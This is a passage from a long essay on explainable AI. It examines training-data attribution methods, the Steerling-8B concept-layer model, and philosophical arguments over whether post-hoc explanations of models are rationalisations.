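We can do this by hand for the model trained on 2 and then 4. If w₁ and w₂ scale the two steps, the derivatives of the final value are 0.5 and 1.5. Skipping either step alone lowers the final value by exactly that step's derivative. Skipping both lowers it by 2.5, which is more than the derivatives' sum of 2, because the examples interact.

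Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, as we would expect if examples interact. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC and calls its predictions near-perfect, but cites the original experiments as evidence.

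These are by far the best results on agreement with real retraining, but they concern groups of examples, and a good prediction for a group doesn't guarantee accurate scores for its members. The method needs the full training recipe, so nobody can apply it to a model they have only downloaded. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in w, and with many standard recipes it doesn't. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the attribution leaves out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

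### Attributing to all the models training could produce

The other fix keeps the randomness of training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions produced by training with and without it.

They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the predicted outputs with those of retrained networks. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy".

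In the husky example, suppose the average effects of removing different photographs have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the choice of seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even a perfect list of the average effects would then have a correlation of only 0.2 with the effects measured in single retraining runs. If we average each measurement over 100 seeds, the correlation rises to 0.89. A low correlation with single runs is therefore weak evidence against a method that aims to predict averages.

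Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a new justification. They prove that, if training settles into a local minimum and some further conditions hold, the result of differentiating through training approaches the influence formula as training continues, except for movement in directions where the loss is flat. The minimum doesn't have to be unique. We can train many models and shift each one by the formula to get an approximate sample of the models that training without a given example would produce.

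But someone still has to choose how to compare two distributions. Suppose the loss on the neighbour's husky is always 0.5 when a certain photograph is in the training data, but without the photograph it is 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the other half. Removing the photograph changes the loss in every run but not the average loss. In the concrete experiments, the ranking of groups of examples by their effect on the variance was about as far from the ranking by their effect on the average as a random ranking would be.

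Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's results over many seeds gives the average effect. However, we can't recover one model's result from that average. In the example with 2 and 4, the 2 adds 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.25. The app's developer needs the average if she is about to retrain with a new seed, but to find out why the model she released made its mistake, she needs the result for the seed she used.

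### Specification and estimation

The effect of removing a training example is a definite number once we specify the starting weights, the order of the examples, what replaces the removed example, when training stops and what to measure. Anyone with enough computing power could find it by training with and without the example and subtracting one measurement from the other. This differs from dividing x₁·x₂ between its inputs, where even knowing every output of the model doesn't determine each input's share.

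For a released model, the training records can settle some of these choices. They give the actual seed and order, so the developer doesn't have to pick them. In this respect the attribution is closer to determinate than one that needs an arbitrary baseline. The records don't show what, if anything, would have replaced a removed example. Ilyas and Engstrom set the example's weight to zero and leave its place empty, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the number of training steps the same, so other examples take its place. If a passage appeared in both a language model's original training and its later fine-tuning, we must also specify which appearance to remove. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects that influence functions can't separate the two because they use only the final model.

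The remaining difficulty is estimating the attributions. The near-zero correlations for single runs reflect measurement noise, and MAGIC's results show that a better calculation can closely predict the outcome of retraining when the seed is fixed. Neither noise nor inaccurate calculation suggests that there is no attribution to measure.

These definite numbers are effects, though, and need not add up to any particular total. If the training data contain two copies of the mislabelled husky and either is enough to cause the error, removing one copy changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. The same happened with the maximum of x₁ and x₂. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) uses Shapley values to divide the credit between training examples, but this again relies on the fairness axioms and splits interactions equally.

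### Reporting resemblance instead

A system can avoid the counterfactual by reporting training examples that resemble its output, without claiming that they influenced it. The language model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs does this. It converts the output and the training passages into vectors with the same encoder it uses for prediction, then retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the output's.

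Searching the training data for similar passages takes much less computation than retraining, and the answer is well-defined once we fix the encoder and the measure of similarity. The retrieved passages may help a user to check a claim or notice copied text. But they come from the training data only because the program searches nowhere else. The same calculation would work on a book published after training ended, and might give it the highest score.

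Resemblance also doesn't show whether a training example pushed the model towards its mistake or away from it. A photograph of a husky labelled "wolf" and a nearly identical one labelled "husky" could both score highly, although they probably had opposite effects. The developer would have to read the labels herself, and she still wouldn't know whether deleting the mislabelled photograph would help.

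A model's outputs also don't determine which training examples count as similar. Suppose an output has the internal vector (1, 1), and two training passages have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both passages have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the output. If we make the second coordinate ten times larger and the weights that multiply it ten times smaller, the model's predictions stay the same, but the similarities become 0.10 for the first passage and 0.995 for the second.

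## Models trained to have an attribution

Ordinary training doesn't determine what counts as an absent input, or which directions in a hidden state count as its parts. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs propose choosing both in advance and then training the model to conform to those choices. Their August 2026 paper describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that they built this way. The sceptical argument's first premise, that training rewards only prediction, is false of this model.

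### Five conditions

The paper calls a model inherently interpretable only with respect to a stated kind of attribution and a stated set of interventions. The model then has to meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the quantities that get credit take part in computing the output. A probe that finds a patient's age in a hidden state fails this condition if the model never uses the age.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts how an intervention will change a logit before anyone runs it. If the actual change is Δ and the predicted change is Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| must be no more than a stated tolerance ξ. A gradient of zero fails if resetting the input would lower the output.
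- Validity: training covered the altered states that the interventions produce. Blacking out parts of a photograph fails for a network that never saw black patches in training.
- Interpretation: people's description of each quantity is accurate. This fails if a quantity labelled "sports" also encodes gender.
- Coverage: the credited quantities account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest. If the concepts supply 0.1 of a logit of 5.0, the model fails for any ζ above 2%.

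Someone still has to choose ξ and ζ, and a model that passes at 80% coverage may fail at 95%. The conditions apply only to the stated attributions, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole network.

Steerling-8B's search for similar training passages doesn't fully meet the first condition. A separate model produces the vectors for the stored passages, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's internal vectors to match them.

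### A token for missing text

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Its training replaces a random share of the tokens with a special mask token and rewards the model for recovering the originals. An analyst can therefore remove a word by replacing it with the mask token, which the model saw throughout training. When Guide Labs later trained the model to follow instructions, it masked tokens in users' prompts as well as in the replies, so that prompts with parts removed would also be in-distribution.

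This makes the mask token a much better baseline than a blank or a zero, because the model itself gives us a reason to use it. But it doesn't quite mean that nothing was there. It tells the model that some token occupies the position, and training rewards the model for inferring which one. A perfectly trained model would predict a missing word y with probability

p(y | visible tokens) = E[p(y | all tokens) | visible tokens]

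where "all tokens" means the rest of the text available to the model. It would average over everything that could plausibly fill the other gaps. This is the conditional definition of absence, which spreads credit among related inputs. Here the model does the averaging itself, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it from data.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of", with "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" treated as one token each. Masking "Paris" lowers the logit for "France" by only 0.1, because "Eiffel Tower" also identifies the city. Masking "Eiffel Tower" lowers it by 0.2, and masking both lowers it by 4. Someone who masks one token at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

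One reply is to mask both "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower". Training masks random sets of tokens, so the model can handle combined removals as well as single ones, and we can measure the interaction. But masking doesn't determine how to divide the combined effect of 4. Shapley values would give 1.95 to "Paris" and 2.05 to "Eiffel Tower", but only because of their axioms. We would also have to think of testing the pair.

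Steerling-8B computes input attributions with integrated gradients, along a path from the mask token's vector to the actual token's vector. Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on the states along this path, but that seems wrong, because training put either a mask or a real token at each position, never a vector between the two. It is therefore safer to compute attributions by replacing whole tokens.

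### Splitting a logit into concepts

For attributions to its interior, Steerling-8B has an extra layer between the main network and the output weights. From the hidden state h, the layer calculates an activation between 0 and 1 for each of about 33,000 named concepts, such as "medicine". It does the same for roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. Each concept has a learned vector, and the layer splits the hidden state into three parts:

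h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation, u is the same sum for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual, which is whatever remains. Taking the dot product with the output vector W_y splits the logit in the same way:

ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

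The sum is exact only because ε is defined as h − k − u, which makes the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. We could choose two random vectors, name them "medicine" and "giving advice", and split an ordinary model's logits just as exactly. A sparse autoencoder with an error term would also give an exact sum.

The difference is in the training. It randomly switched off parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, which discouraged the model from relying on it. One term in the loss rewarded named activations that matched labels on the training text, and another trained the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones missed. For much of the training, labelled concepts replaced some of the model's predicted ones, so the output weights had to learn to use them.

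### Deleting a concept

Suppose a user asks about a sore knee and the logit for "doctor" is 5.0. The concept "medicine" contributes 2.1, "giving advice" contributes 1.4, and the residual contributes 1.5. If we set the activation of "giving advice" to zero and change nothing else, the logit falls to exactly 3.6. If we set both activations to zero, it falls to 1.5. Because the last step is a sum, the concepts don't interact there, and no joint effect has to be divided between them.

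"Leave everything else alone" has to include the residual, ε. If the program recalculated ε after the deletion, ε would grow from 1.5 to 2.9 and the logit would still be 5.0. The prediction of 3.6 is therefore correct for one particular edit to the last step. Suppressing the idea of advice earlier in the network could also change the other activations, and we can't work out by how much from the three numbers.

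To explain why the model chose "doctor", we also need to compare its logit with another word's, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the main alternative is "nurse".

| Source | "doctor" | "nurse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Giving advice | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

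"Medicine" contributes most to the logit for "doctor", but deleting it would leave "doctor" ahead by 0.4. Deleting "giving advice" would put "nurse" ahead, 3.9 to 3.6. A user who saw only the first column would probably pick the wrong concept as the reason for the choice.

### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was large enough, so it had a language model tag 44 million short passages. It grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages for training. The meaning of "medicine" in Steerling-8B therefore depends partly on how ordinary, unexplained models tagged and labelled text.

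To check the names, Guide Labs showed people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. Nine people proposed names for 100 lists and rated how coherent each list was. They found a recognisable concept in the list in 55% of the 303 responses and rated the list incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the lists on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The Guide Labs names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72.

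This is good evidence that most of the names suit the lists, although the sample was small. It isn't evidence about Steerling-8B, because the lists came from the labelled text, not the model. The activation called "medicine" could still respond to something else. In a more relevant test, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's vector raises most. The finished model's concepts averaged 3.81 out of 5.

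### How much do the concepts carry?

Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual, and calculate the residual's share of the total. That share averaged 14.9% after the main training run, 12.4% after a second stage, and 10.7% after training on instructions. In the "doctor" example it is 30%.

The remaining 89.3% includes the unnamed concepts, so only part of it can be read as a list of familiar topics. Removing the residual would have reduced its share to zero, but Guide Labs found that this lowered performance too much.

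To measure how much the concept layer increases loss, Guide Labs trained two types of small language model with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of compute. The best achievable loss fell roughly as a power of compute. For ordinary next-token models, the exponent was −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without and −0.072 with. A more negative exponent means faster improvement, but according to the paper, the smallest models started at a disadvantage. When the main network had ten million weights, the concept layer made up about 89% of the model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Still, the results suggest that the loss added by the layer doesn't grow with scale over this range.

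All four of the paper's measures of interpretability also improved with compute in the small models, though none of them tests input attribution. One measure is the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. Steerling-8B scored 1.55 after the second stage, which Madsen and colleagues count as better than expected because a curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16. But a second curve, which used model size and amount of data separately and fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62. Training on instructions then raised the overlap to 2.86.

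Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmark tests. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scored about 11% lower in relative terms. Llama 2 7B scored 48.2% and OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These models differ in data and design as well as compute, so the paired small models are better evidence of how much making a model interpretable lowers its performance.

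### An intervention that failed

Adding a concept's vector inside the network should make the model write about that concept. This is a harder test than deleting a term from the final sum, because arithmetic doesn't guarantee the result. Near the end of the main training run, Guide Labs tried this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model scored how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 out of 2 on the two measures combined, and adding the vector scored 1.02. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers tried to activate them.

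Madsen and colleagues blame a failure of validity, since the model's training had not included such additions. When they trained the model to respond to the additions, the score rose to 1.15. This supports their general argument that an intervention has to be part of training, but also shows that an exact sum at the last layer doesn't guarantee control over what the model writes.

All these figures come from the developer, which also chose the measures. An outside group could fine-tune Steerling-8B on text with a planted clue and check whether its attributions point to the clue. It could also retrain a small version with several random seeds and compare the attributions. Madsen and colleagues argue that fixing the list of concepts, the baseline and the way contributions are added up reduces the Rashomon effect. Fixing these makes attributions from different runs easier to compare, but "medicine"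 could still contribute 2.1 in one run and 0.6 in another.

### Earlier attempts

The concept layer derives from concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. These models predict human-labelled concepts, then compute an answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might predict "red wings" and "long beak" and give each a weight. If the list leaves out something useful, such as the bird's song, the classifier can't use it, so later versions added unnamed concepts.

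Training with masks also came earlier. The 2024 position paper by Madsen and colleagues, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describes work that fine-tuned RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on partly masked text, without changing its architecture. Researchers could then test a list of supposedly important words by masking them, without giving the model a kind of input it hadn't been trained on, and search for the list that did best on this test.

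*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts with a finished model instead. It defines an attribution as the smallest set of pixels we can keep so that replacing the rest with a chosen filler changes the output by no more than ε on average. In a photograph of a camel, the sky should be replaceable. But if a flat blue patch there changes the classifier's output too much, the smallest set may have to include the sky. The method therefore tunes a copy of the classifier until filler in unimportant places has little effect on its output, while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Because the unimportant places aren't known in advance, the method alternates between finding them and tuning the copy.

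Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, this kind of attribution finds exactly the parts of the picture that carry information about the label. The model must be the best possible predictor and tolerate the filler, and the informative parts must not be redundant. If the hump and the sand would each be enough to identify a camel, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The attribution describes the tuned copy, not the original model. Similar outputs don't show that the two work in the same way, which was Rudin's objection to explaining a model by imitating it. A company can avoid this problem by replacing the original with the copy.

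### Hidden information in a named concept

Suppose the "sports" activation in a language model is also higher when a text is about a man. Researchers call this concept leakage. If the "sports" vector raises the logit for "he", deleting "sports" would lower that logit by exactly the predicted amount, but someone who read the attribution would wrongly conclude that the model wrote "he" because the text was about sport.

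Steerling-8B offers some protection against leakage, because anyone can list the tokens that a concept's vector makes more likely and notice "he" among them. Checking everything that activates the concept is harder. Replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones during training also discourages leakage, but Guide Labs phased this out because a model in use has no labels.

The labels leave another gap. In the main training data they say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying where. The loss combines the activations kₜ at the masked positions into

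1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

which is the probability that the concept appears at least once, if the positions are independent. For two positions, activations of 0.9 and 0 give 0.9, and so do activations of 0 and 0.9. The labels therefore don't determine which word should activate the concept. Guide Labs used labels for individual tokens when it trained the model to respond to added vectors, but that was a small part of the training.

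### Choosing the answer first

The concept layer explains only the last step. It can show that "medicine" contributed 2.1, but not how the network computed the activation of "medicine". We can partly fill this gap by masking words in the prompt and measuring that activation instead of the logit. This would show which words the activation depends on, but not how billions of weights produced it from those words.

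A network might even compute its answer before it selects the evidence. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how this could happen in a system with two parts. A selector picks a few words from a review, and a classifier uses only those words to classify the review as positive or negative. The selected words seem like a natural explanation of the classification.

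But the selector could read the whole review and classify it itself, then pass on the first word if the review is positive and the first two if it is negative. The classifier would only have to count the words. It could be as accurate as the selector, and it would have received only those words, but they wouldn't explain why the review was positive. The problem could be hard to spot if the selector first decided that the review was positive and then passed on the review's three most positive words.

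Zheng and colleagues also tested two trained systems by replacing single words in film reviews with near-synonyms. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed 33.5% of the time in one system and 22.6% in the other. Graduate students who tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences got 45 of 80 right, which is close to chance. These results show that the selectors are hard to understand, but not that they were using a code, since a selector without one might also switch between two equally good words.

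A similar problem can arise when a separate network learns to produce explanations alongside a predictor. The 2024 position paper reports that such networks often learn to encode the prediction in the explanation.

Steerling-8B has less freedom than the selector because its named concepts have to match labels. However, the labels describe the complete passage, including the words the model has to fill in. The network could first work out that the missing word is probably "doctor" and then activate "medicine" because "doctor" is a medical word. Training would reward this just as much as identifying the topic first and using it to find the word. "Medicine" adds 2.1 at the last step either way, but it explains how the network arrived at "doctor" only if the network used the topic to find the word.

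### Does it matter that someone designed it?

Guide Labs chose the mask token, the list of concepts and the rule that contributions add up, so it partly stipulated the attribution. Similarly, a firm that makes its staff file every payment under "travel", "meals" or "other" gets an exact figure for travel. A firm with different categories would get a different figure, and both could be right about their own accounts. But the figure is informative only if staff file payments correctly and "other" stays small, and an auditor has to check the payments to find that out.

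For Steerling-8B, the equivalent checks are whether the concept labelled "medicine" responds to text about medicine, how much the residual contributes to the output, and whether interventions inside the network have the expected effects. A model can be trained to pass these checks, but announcing that it passes them doesn't make it true. Correctly predicting the effect of deleting a term from the final sum is weak evidence, because the prediction would also be correct if the terms were random vectors. Correctly predicting how an edit earlier in the network changes the model's writing would be much stronger evidence.

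If the attributions pass such tests, it doesn't seem to matter that someone designed them. We don't doubt the contributions in a linear regression because a statistician chose a linear formula. But the design limits what we can learn from them. Steerling-8B's concepts may explain why it wrote "doctor", but not why Llama 3, which had no layer of such concepts, would write the same word.

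## What a rationalisation is, and whether post-hoc explanations are rationalisations

Most models in use, including Llama 3, weren't trained to have a particular attribution, so explanations of their outputs have to come from methods applied afterwards. Critics often call these explanations rationalisations, meaning that they make an output look sensible but don't come from whatever produced it. The word has other uses, and not all of them are criticisms.

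### What people mean by "rationalisation"

Psychologists use "rationalisation" for reasons that people sincerely give for their behaviour but that didn't cause it. The classic evidence is in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. When the experimenters asked for reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

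The shoppers may have been partly right, if the last pair they handled seemed to have a finer knit and they chose it for that reason. A later experiment is harder to explain this way. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. In many other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and one mentioned liking earrings, although only the woman in the rejected photograph wore them.

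Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) uses "rationalisation" in a non-pejorative sense, to mean explaining an action by the agent's reason for it. If a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it, that want and belief rationalise his action. Davidson argued that such explanations are causal. Someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for another reason, and Davidson thought the reason they acted on was the one that caused the action. A correct rationalisation, in his sense, therefore identifies a reason that actually caused the action.

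In explainable AI, whether an explanation counts as a rationalisation usually depends on where it comes from. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from a separate system or from watching the model's decisions from outside, and "introspective" if it comes from the process that made the decision. They point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, and claim that only one of these explanations matches the process.

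Whether an explanation comes from outside is a poor guide to whether it is true. In the stockings experiment, the people who introspected were wrong about what affected their choices. The experimenters were right, although they worked from outside and after the fact. Someone who can't see the formula 3x₁ + 2x₂ can still change x₂ from 1 to 0, watch the output fall by 2, and correctly report the effect. Sheh and Monteath would classify that report as a post-hoc rationalisation, but it isn't one in the psychologist's sense.

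### The argument from imitation

The main argument that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations in the critical sense starts from Rudin's claim that an explanation can't match the original model completely. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, add a claim about honesty. They call explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design", although they don't mean that an algorithm has intentions. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

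1. A post-hoc method explains a complicated model, f, with a simpler model, h.
2. If h matched f everywhere, it would be the same model and we wouldn't need both, so h must differ from f.
3. The reasons we read off h are therefore not the actual reasons for f's decision.
4. Whoever provides the explanation presents them as the actual reasons.
5. Presenting a reason as the actual one when it isn't is rationalisation.

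Babic and Cohen give the example of an imaginary law school that considers only applicants' college grades, out of 4, and their scores on an admission test. On data for 150 invented applicants, a small neural network makes six mistakes and a linear model makes nine. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. The school uses the network but explains it with a straight line that is close to the curve for test scores around 165. For an applicant with a score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of 3.0 is enough, but the network requires about 3.4. If she relied on the line and raised her average from 2.8 to 3.1, she would still be rejected.

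This is a real failure, but it doesn't establish the general argument, partly because not every post-hoc method builds an imitation of the model. Leave-one-out runs the original model twice and subtracts one output from the other, so there is no second model that could work differently from the original. Babic and Cohen limit their argument to LIME and similar methods, including SHAP.

h can also differ from f without giving the wrong reasons. Under Boyle's law, halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. No real gas follows the law exactly, because molecules take up space and attract each other, but it explains very well why a bicycle pump gets harder to push. If simplification alone made an explanation a rationalisation, nearly every scientific model would be one. The law school's line has the same kind of limits, since it describes the network well for scores around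 165 but badly for scores around 175.

LIME would draw a new line for the applicant with 175. Babic and Cohen think this makes things worse, because applicants who compared their explanations would find that no single line accounts for all the decisions. They compare the school to someone who rejects a man by saying that she won't date anyone under six feet, then dates a man of 5 feet 8. But she stated a general rule, and her later choice showed that it was false. A local line describes only the decisions for similar applicants. The curve y = x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1 and a slope of 4 at x = 2, and a person can sincerely report both. The school misleads people only if it tells each applicant that her line is the rule for everyone.

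### The clerk and the judge

Babic and Cohen compare explanation algorithms to a clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk sees that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high-school diploma in prison, so he cites the lack of a diploma. He doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If all the successful prisoners had also worn blue T-shirts, the records would have supported that reason equally well. Babic and Cohen say that explanation algorithms can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

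That is true of an imitation fitted only to past decisions, but LIME does something the clerk can't do. It runs the model on altered versions of the input, z, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original. Suppose the model grants parole exactly when a prisoner has a diploma, and every past prisoner with a diploma wore a blue T-shirt. The records can't separate the two. But the altered inputs include a diploma without a blue T-shirt, for which the model outputs 1, and a blue T-shirt without a diploma, for which it outputs 0. The best linear fit gives the diploma a weight of 1 and the T-shirt a weight of 0. It is as if the clerk could ask the judge about imaginary prisoners and always get the answer she would really have given.

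How well this works depends on the alterations. A conditional method that never separates diplomas from T-shirts would still split the credit between them, and unrealistic alterations bring back the problem of extrapolation. But these are faults in an experiment on the model, and the clerk didn't do an experiment.

The premise about presentation is the most convincing, but it concerns the people who give the explanation more than the algorithm. Babic and Cohen themselves suggest that a truthful school could describe its line as an approximation and its best guess at the formula, and nothing about that seems insincere. A school that called the line its admissions rule would be making a false claim, which an applicant could not easily detect.

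Some people think sincerity isn't needed here. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom Babic and Cohen discuss, argues that a bank should be able to justify a refusal with legitimate reasons, even if they aren't the ones that produced it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) give a similar example in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. A manager rejects a proposal because it would weaken her own position, but says that there is no money for it. If there really is no money, she has given a good justification. But they concede that her answer is a bad guide to action, because finding the money wouldn't change her mind.

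Davidson distinguishes between having a reason for an action and acting on that reason. An institution can reasonably offer a justification for a decision as long as it doesn't claim to be reporting how the decision was made. US lenders have less freedom to do this, because the rules on refusal notices require them to give the actual principal reasons.

### When a bank can pick its explanation

A bank can mislead an applicant even if everything in its explanation is true. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue. When many explanations are available, the bank can choose one that is hard to contest.

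The bank has many explanations to choose from. On a credit dataset with 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual, each stating a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. The bank can also change an attribution by choosing a different method, different settings or a different reference dataset. In one of their examples, using a reference dataset of only the person's own group, instead of everyone, moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

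The bank can even influence the explanation by changing the model. Many methods test models on unrealistic inputs, such as a mortgage without a house. The bank could change how its model responds to those inputs, and so change the attributions, without changing the decision for any real applicant.

An explanation can be true and still be a rationalisation. "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income" and "you would have got it with £3,000 less debt" can both be true of the same applicant. If the bank also had a true explanation involving her postcode, but mentioned only income because of how it would sound, its statement would be accurate. It would still be a rationalisation, and it would hide what she most needed to know.

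Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier on breast-cancer data until it was 96% accurate, and trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The two classifiers' Shapley values were hard to tell apart. The attributions for the random-label classifier may still be correct, because that classifier also computes something. But the result means that a sensible-looking chart of Shapley values is no evidence that a model has learned anything about cancer.

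They advise an outside examiner who can run the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. If she suspects discrimination, she can compare decisions for similar people in different groups. That seems right for an examiner with a specific suspicion. The applicant usually can't run the model, so she would benefit more from a regulator that made every lender use the same method, although lenders could still adjust the model.

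### Explanations as idealisations

If simplified explanations are not automatically rationalisations, we need an account of what makes some of them good. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that we should aim for understanding, which doesn't require every statement to be true. Scientists understand gases partly by treating molecules as if they were points. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for such idealisations, and thinks a simple model of a neural network can be one. Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) uses the same comparison with scientific idealisations to answer what he calls the rationalization objection.

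This answers Rudin's point about imperfect fidelity, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is a good idealisation. Physicists know roughly at what pressures Boyle's law fails and why, but users of an explanation seldom know where it fails or why. The law school's line would be a respectable idealisation if the school added "accurate for test scores from 160 to 170". Without that range, the applicant who scored 175 can't know that the line is useless to her.

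Páez's further reason for relaxing the demand for truth is that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's individual decisions, even after examining all the weights. That is too pessimistic. A true account of everything the network did may be incomprehensible, but we can run the model and learn that it would have accepted the applicant if their average had been 3.4.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, asks for "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within stated limits. Oh also replies to critics that models built to be interpretable only approximate the world, so anyone who accepts them should accept explanations that only approximate a model. The comparison doesn't quite work, because an approximate explanation of a network can be wrong about the rule the network applies. If a school admits students with a linear model, the model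 may be wrong about who will do well, but its formula is exactly the rule the school applied.

Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to tell the two groups apart and used attributions to see which parts of the images mattered. This led them to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, which are clusters of insulin-producing cells. After allowing for age, sex and body mass, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were closer to fat cells.

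This is a good use of attribution, but the evidence for the finding comes from the tissue measurements. The finding would be just as secure if the heatmaps had completely misdescribed the network and pointed to fat cells by luck. The study therefore supports using post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses about diabetes, but gives much less support for treating them as accounts of how the network reached its diagnosis.

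Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations on the grounds that they are useful to doctors. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. But Jacovi and Goldberg's system with random highlights would help its users too, so the improvement doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. This is more relevant, because a mere rationalisation should not improve those predictions.

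They add that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, yet we rely on them, so it is unfair to hold AI to a higher standard. The stockings experiment supports their view of people, but it seems a better reason to trust people's explanations less. Oh also notes that we can examine an AI system's internal states in ways we can't examine a person's. If we can check AI explanations but not human ones, it is reasonable to hold AI to a higher standard.

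### Explanations as summary statistics

Another account avoids the comparison with human reasons altogether. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat a post-hoc explanation as a statistic of a function. A mean turns a long list of incomes into one number. In the same way, an explanation method F takes a model f, a distribution of data D and an input x, and returns a short list of k numbers:

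F(f, D, x) = (s₁, …, s_k)

Shapley values, gradients, fairness measures and a model's error rate all fit this definition. A statistic has an interpretation, in their sense, if it captures some intuitive idea and we know clearly how the two are related. Counterfactual explanations have one, because they show what would have to change to get a different decision. In their view, attributions don't have one. Many methods are meant to measure which features are important, but they give different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

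They contrast this with computability, where several very different-looking definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured a single idea. A proof that only one formula has all the properties we want would also help. Shapley's theorem is a proof of this kind, but it helps only if we already think that importance must satisfy his axioms.

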